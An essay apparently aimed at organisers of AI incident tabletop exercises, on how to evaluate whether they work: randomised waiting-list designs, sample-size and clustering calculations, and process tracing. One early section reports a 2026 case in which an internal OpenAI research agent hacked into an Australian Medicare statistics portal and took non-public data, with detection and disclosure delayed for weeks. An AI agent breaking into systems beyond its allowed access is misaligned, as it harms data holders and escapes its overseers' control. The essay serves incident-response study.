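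A typical AI exercise at a think tank offers little of either benefit, because there is rarely a procedure to learn and the players are unlikely to be on duty together. An exercise would be more useful if it brought together the person at an AI company who decides whether to report an incident and the government official who would receive the report.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

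The response to a real incident in 2026 depended on that contact. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

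| Step | Dates | Time taken | Exercise that might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Plant a harmless fake breach and time its discovery |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Talk through who informs a foreign government, and how soon |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Send a test message at night |
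| Its security team confirms the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Probably none, since this is technical work |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Talk through when the agency must alert others |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to an inbox that Services Australia kept for tip-offs from the public and checked once a day. The agency also had a 24-hour security centre. If someone at OpenAI had known whom to ring there, the email would not have gone unread for a day and a half.

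The longest delay was in detecting the breach, which a tabletop exercise was least likely to speed up. OpenAI found the breach by looking back over billions of runs, so for weeks nobody had a decision to make. Players in a tabletop always know there is a crisis because the facilitator tells them. Debating whether to shut down an agent is good practice for containment, but it helps only if the company's monitoring detects the agent in time.

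The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are a better target for an exercise. In an afternoon, people can usefully talk through whether to tell a foreign government, who signs the message and how much to investigate first. Of the company's delays that a discussion might have prevented, this was also the most damaging, since Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach.

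Information Age's day-by-day account up to 15 September mentions no earlier exercise at OpenAI or Services Australia, though either may have held one privately. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, which could ask both organisations when they last rehearsed an incident like this, who took part and whether anyone asked whom to call.

As incidents accumulate, investigators could compare companies that had rehearsed with companies that had not. The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure, because a company that never reviews its agents' past runs will find few breaches and so look the safest. The time between discovering a breach and telling the people affected is a fairer measure, though a careful company will probably do better on it whether or not it holds exercises.

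## Designing a study that could detect an effect

Randomly assigning who plays lets an organiser separate the effect of an exercise from the carefulness of those who choose to hold one. It tends to balance carefulness, interest in AI and everything else between the groups. If the players later make better decisions than the non-players, by more than chance would explain, the exercise is the likely reason.

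Randomised trials of tabletop exercises are rare. Only one of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed was randomised, and it followed 83 Thai paramedic students for a week. But researchers have tested other kinds of training by randomly assigning mayors and civil servants to receive it, and their methods would suit an AI exercise.

### Drawing lots for who plays first

Officials may refuse random assignment if it could exclude them from the exercise. A waiting list is easier to accept because everyone eventually plays. Half of them play six months later and serve as the control group until then. This design also needs no extra institutions. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* describes a Korean exercise for nurses that had no control group because pandemic rules stopped the researchers from finding more hospitals. A waiting list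 among the nurses they already had might have provided one.

A waiting-list study of a two-hour exercise about rogue AI agents could include 288 officials. On each of 12 dates, 24 of them would arrive and half of those would play.

| When | Playing group (144 people) | Waiting group (144 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Fill in a survey, then open an envelope with their group | The same |
| Next two hours | Play in sessions of 12 | Attend a briefing on the same facts |
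| Before leaving | Answer the survey again | The same |
| Six months later | Answer it again, write a one-page memo about a new incident, and send in any plan their office has changed | The same |
| After that | Nothing more | Play the exercise |

It is important to randomize participants after they arrive, as a Brazilian experiment did. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which group each mayor had been in phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

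A short session seems to have changed what governments did more than a year later, which is encouraging for anyone who runs two-hour exercises. But the policy was cheap, and a mayor could adopt it without asking many other people. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

Low attendance is one reason for the uncertainty. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the session could change the gap between the invited and uninvited groups by only about four points. The researchers in effect divided that by the share who attended to get an effect of 10 points. Detecting an effect diluted this much takes about seven times as many people (1 ÷ 0.38²) as it would if everyone invited had come. Washington has the same problem. In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues invited 284 policy practitioners to a one-day event,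 of whom 124 accepted and 55 took part. They handed out envelopes with each person's schedule at the door, so people who stayed away did not dilute the comparison.

Lots should be drawn by office, so that colleagues are in the same group and players are less likely to pass on what they learned to people in the waiting group. Hjort and colleagues found that the tax officials of mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, although the officials themselves had not attended.

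The briefing should take as long as the exercise and contain the same facts, so that only the role play and discussion differ. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) used a similarly matched comparison with about 200 newly recruited Pakistani officials. A lottery assigned each official either a book on how to tell cause from correlation or a self-help book. Both groups wrote essays, watched a lecture by an author of their book and competed for the same prizes, so extra attention could not explain the results.

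Six months later, the officials chose between a deworming programme and computer labs for schools. The researchers were about to present evidence for deworming, so the form included a recommendation for computer labs to counter any wish to please them. The share of trained officials choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% after they read the evidence. An evaluator of an AI exercise could similarly attach to the six-month memo a note from an invented adviser recommending a hasty shutdown.

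### Choosing the outcome in advance

The evaluator should choose one main outcome before anyone plays, because the result can depend on which outcome they pick. In the science funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a personalised AI scenario made the risk feel much closer than a placebo did, but the two groups rated how much American science benefits them almost identically, at 3.84 and 3.83 out of 5. A researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report a large effect or none. If an exercise does nothing and the evaluator tests 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

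A public registry entry can hold the evaluator to her choice of primary outcome if it is specific. The entry for *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, a trial of training for elected officials in Europe, lists the primary outcomes as "Survey and behavioral data from participating officials". That line alone would rule out very few measures, though a separate analysis plan may be more specific. "The coders' average mark, from 0 to 10, on the six-month memo" would be a better entry.

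The memo is a good main outcome because both groups can write one and writing it requires a decision. It should describe a new incident, such as an AI agent found inside a hospital network, so that players can't repeat what they said in the exercise. Two coders mark each memo against a checklist fixed in advance, with items such as whether the writer asks for the missing facts, notifies the right organisations and checks who has legal authority.

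The coders must not know who played. An assistant can shuffle the memos and remove names and any mention of the exercise. At the end, each coder guesses which group each writer was in. If the coders are right much more than half the time, something in the memos revealed who played.

Participants know the memo is a test, so the plans their offices send in are closer to real conduct. The same coders can score those plans. As secondary outcomes, the survey can add factual questions and forecasts that can be scored later.

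### How many players

The number of players depends mainly on how large an effect the study needs to detect. The usual formula for each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 provides 80% power, meaning 80 out of 100 such studies would detect an effect of size d if it existed. For an effect of half a standard deviation, n is 15.68 ÷ 0.25, or about 63 people per group. An effect that large would put the average player ahead of about 69% of the waiting group.

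That figure assumes that every player is independent, but people in one session hear the same arguments and may all follow one persuasive general. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they become, as the share of an outcome's total variation that comes from differences between sessions. It ranges from 0, where people in the same session are no more alike than people in different ones, to 1, where everyone in a session gives the same answer and 12 players provide no more information than one.

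To allow for similarity among people in the same session, the evaluator multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per session and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With 12 players and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The study then needs about 133 people, or 12 sessions, per group. The 0.1 is an assumption that the evaluator can check against data from the first few sessions.

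| True effect (standard deviations) | People per group if independent | People per group with a correlation of 0.1 | Sessions of 12 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 53 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 133 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 128 | 269 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 824 | 69 |

An effect of half a standard deviation is probably optimistic for a two-hour session compared with a good briefing. Mehmood and colleagues found gains of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations in official exams, but their trainees had spent months on a book, essays and workshops. Players of the climate game World Climate gained only 0.20 to 0.38, in a study without a control group. Detecting an effect of about 0.35 requires 23 sessions per group.

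RAND, the largest organiser, could run this study. It would need 24 sessions, 12 for the players and 12 for the waiting group, which is less than half of the 52 that Girven reported for about a year of RAND's programme. At RAND, Shenk and colleagues ran ten sessions with 119 people on the Viral Uplift scenario alone, two short of filling one group, but had no comparison group. RAND has also sustained a programme of this size before, running 31 exercises with American health departments between 2003 and 2006 (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007, *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*).

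Most organisers work on a much smaller scale. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. A study comparing three sessions of 17 people with three briefings of the same size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot in which about half of 42 people read about an AI-driven conflict before estimating the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. Even without clustering, an effect would have to be almost as large for the pilot to detect it reliably.

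One way to reduce the number of sessions is to have each person in the waiting group read the briefing alone. Those people then don't influence one another, so only the players' sample size needs the multiplier. The study then needs about 98 people per group and nine sessions. The US National Institutes of Health offers a free calculator for this design among its *Sample Size Calculators* and advises researchers to work with a statistician. That is good advice here because the simple formulas slightly underestimate the sample needed when there are so few sessions.

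Dropouts only slightly increase the number of sessions needed. If a quarter of the players don't reply at six months, nine remain in each session, the multiplier falls to 1.8 and the study needs 13 sessions instead of 12. Uneven dropout is a bigger danger, because if more people drop out of one group than the other, those who still reply may no longer be comparable.

Another design lets everyone play at once. Half the participants play a cyberattack scenario and read about a pandemic, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone then answers questions on both subjects, and each group serves as the control for the other. Nellis and colleagues used a related design in Washington, where each participant heard four presentations in random order and answered the same questions after each one. They could therefore use 46 to 49 of their 55 participants in every comparison. In an exercise, however,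 practice with one crisis may help with the other, for example by teaching people to ask who has legal authority. The study would miss this general benefit, which may be the most valuable.

### How many institutions

Organisers ultimately want institutions to change, and a trial of that needs far more of them than usually exist. Suppose that 10% of institutions would improve their AI incident plan within six months anyway, and that an exercise raises this to 30%. The number needed per group is:

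n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or about 59 institutions per group and 118 in total. Tripling the rate of change would be a large effect, and detecting a smaller one would take more institutions.

Researchers could run a trial in Brazil because it has 5,570 municipalities. They could test an AI exercise the same way on hospitals, water companies or city governments, which are also numerous. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and few countries have a national plan for an AI crisis. Even Britain's 42 local resilience forums would provide only 21 per group. A study of that size would have about a 39% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 30% if the exercise worked.

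### Tracing a single change

An evaluator with only one ministry to study can use process tracing, which tests whether one event caused another by looking for the documents and steps that should exist if it did. Aid organisations face the same difficulty when they try to find out whether their reports or campaigns influenced a government. In a report for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2021), Barbara Befani credits Claire Hutchings at Oxfam with pioneering the method in development evaluation.

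Some evaluators use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an exercise caused a change. Suppose a ministry adopts a procedure for disconnecting data centres four months after an exercise. Based on how often such exercises change nothing, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that this one caused the change. She then finds an email, sent the week after the exercise, in which the head of the drafting team asks for a copy of the after-action report. She judges that such an email would exist in 50% of cases where the exercise was the cause and in 10% of cases where it wasn't, which makes the email five times as likely if the exercise was the cause.

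A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 1.25, which convert back to a probability of 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56%. The evaluator now thinks it slightly more likely than not that the exercise mattered. This result depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same email, an evaluator who starts at 10% ends at 36%, and one who starts at 40% ends at 77%, so the evaluator should publish the result for several starting probabilities.

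*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives estimates for three kinds of evidence that one organisation's publication influenced another's strategy. The last two columns apply these estimates to the 20% starting point.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Probability of influence if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
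| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| The authors shared confidential drafts with the other institution | 70% | 15% | 54% | 8% |
| Large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

Broad agreement between an exercise's findings and a later decision is weak evidence that the exercise influenced the decision, since two organisations that read the same news will often agree. A lack of agreement, though, almost rules out that influence. Identical text is strong evidence of influence because it is hard to explain by coincidence, but its absence proves little because influence often leaves no matching text. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* calls evidence like broad agreement "need to find" and evidence like identical text "love to find", and recommends looking for both.

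Multiplying all three pieces of evidence together gives 96%, but this counts some evidence twice, because documents that share a lot of identical text nearly always agree broadly as well. Leaving out the broad agreement gives 92%, or less if the other two pieces are connected.

For an AI exercise, these documents would be worth looking for:

- **Earlier drafts.** If a draft from before the exercise already contains the procedure, the exercise did not cause it, whatever the participants say.
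- **Distinctive wording or details.** A strange order of steps that appears in the after-action report and then in the plan is strong evidence, once the evaluator has checked that both didn't copy it from a third document.
- **Minutes and emails written at the time.** These count for more than explanations given after someone announces an evaluation.
- **Attendance lists.** If nobody who wrote the plan played, read the report or spoke to a player, it is hard to see how the exercise could have influenced it.

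Interviews are weaker evidence. Befani gives the example of an official on good terms with the organisation being evaluated, who says it influenced her institution. An evaluator who hopes for that answer may treat it as conclusive. To guard against this, Befani recommends testing at least a handful of competing explanations. For the data centre procedure, these might include a real attack in the same months, a routine annual review and another think tank's report. The evaluator should search for evidence of each as hard as she searches for evidence that the exercise had an effect.

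The World Bank's own evaluators applied the method to a bank report that may have shaped a country's reforms. They could not interview the national officials involved, and a local think tank sent them only a short, rather vague statement, so they compared dated drafts. Many ideas missing from the think tank's early papers appeared in the bank's drafts and later in the think tank's own report. The evaluators also found an official speech in which the head of state cited the bank. This is good evidence that the bank influenced the debate, although the evaluators worked for the institution whose influence they were judging. They regretted that, after several years, the bank's staff could no longer remember precise details, so an exercise organiser has good reason to collect documents as they appear.

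Evaluators disagree about whether to express likelihoods as numbers. Befani's article allows ranges or phrases such as "cautiously confident" and mentions a free tool for the calculation. The World Bank guidance recommends leaving numbers out of final reports unless evaluators can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, from Britain's Centre for Development Impact (CDI), favors a compromise of structured tests and written scoring guides. That compromise makes sense for most AI exercises, because nobody has counted how often such emails appear and "five times likelier" is an informed guess. Writing the guess down still helps, because a critic can then argue for a different number, such as three.

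Beginners can follow the worked example in an annex by CDI (2015), which applies the steps of process tracing to the evaluation of a campaign for universal health care. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* summarises an article that applies the Bayesian version to such a campaign in Ghana.

*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development, states that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. More evidence would not remove this limit. Process tracing can make a reader confident that an exercise led to a ministry's new procedure, but it can't show how often exercises do so. An evaluator who traces only the successes will make exercises look more effective than they are, so she should trace every important finding, including those that led to no change.

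### What organisers are likely to object

Confidentiality is the most serious practical obstacle, since ministers won't speak freely if a researcher is assessing them. But the study above needs only surveys that use made-up codes instead of names, memos with the names removed, and dated versions of plans, not a record of what anyone said in the session. Where the plans are secret, someone with clearance can code them and publish only the counts, though outsiders then can't check the coding. Small groups need extra care, because a table by rank could identify the only general in the room. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues hid even the year in which the officials they studied joined the service.

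Many officials will answer surveys. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes a survey of people whom the organisers of any AI exercise would want as players. In Brazil, nine surveyors spent ten months making phone calls and reached 51% of the mayors, but they reached 75% of the chief tax officials and at least one person in 81% of the municipalities. An evaluator who can't reach a minister should therefore ask the person who runs the minister's office. Surveys given in the room also get more answers than surveys emailed the next day. Cabinet members will probably still refuse to write a memo, so process tracing is the better choice for them.

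The study mainly takes officials' time, and they would spend most of that time playing anyway. In the 288-person study, half the officials attend a two-hour briefing and everyone spends perhaps an hour on surveys and the memo, which averages about two extra hours per person. Two coders who take 15 minutes per memo would need 144 hours between them. This extra work would be wasted on an exercise that will run only twice, but it is worthwhile for a programme that uses more than a thousand player hours a year if the answer could change which scenarios the organisers keep.

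A trial may not persuade officials, however. In a survey experiment, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, found that telling officials a study was a randomised trial made them no more likely to change their beliefs. The funders and designers who decide whether to run more sessions need the trial most.

The study can measure whether an exercise builds relationships, although some organisers will say that its real value lies in insight and relationships and that nobody can score either. Six months later, the survey can ask both groups whom they would ring about an AI incident, whether they have that person's number and whether they have spoken since the event. If the players name more people outside their own agency than the waiting group does, the exercise probably built useful contacts. The waiting group's briefing should include a coffee break to keep the comparison fair,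 because people meet at briefings too.

Insight is harder to measure. Before the first session, the analysts can seal a list of the findings they expect. Afterwards, specialists who don't know which findings were on the list rate each finding for novelty and usefulness. If the exercise produces nothing beyond the sealed list, the analysts could have written the report without it. This test won't detect a gradual change in how an official sees the whole subject, and Hjort and colleagues concede that their own experiment misses such effects too. So if a study finds no difference at six months, it shows that the exercise didn't change what the study measured, and an organiser can reasonably argue that the study missed something. But she should then stop telling funders that the exercise improves decisions, unless she can name a result that would prove her wrong.

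### A version without a research budget

An organiser with one session, no statistician and two spare days can still do useful work:

1. Before the invitations go out, write one sentence naming the decision or plan that the exercise should change, and email it to a colleague so that it has a date.
2. Save a copy of the current plan, if there is one.
3. If more people want to come than the room holds, draw lots for the places and send the others the briefing. Offer them the next session.
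4. Ask both groups the same five questions before the session and on the day after it, including two factual questions with known answers.
5. Give each important finding an owner and a deadline before people leave.
6. After six months, email both groups one question: "What have you or your office changed about AI incidents since then?" Ask for the document.
7. Save the new plan, compare it with the old one, and look for at least one other reason why it might have changed.

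ASPR TRACIE, an information service of the US health department, lists free templates for planning and evaluating exercises, so organisers don't have to design every form themselves.

A study with 12 players and 12 people on a waiting list is too small to show that the exercise works, because even without clustering it would reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Counting the changes people report is still useful. If nobody in either group can name a change after six months, the organiser should redesign the exercise before running it again.

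Small organisers could also pool their results. The presentations in Washington came from six teams that had agreed on a common research question and outcome measures for experiments with voters in five countries, so that a single analysis could combine the results. Twelve organisers of AI exercises could do the same by sharing the same scenario, briefing and memo. If each ran one session and assigned places by lottery, together they would have the 12 sessions that the full study needs.
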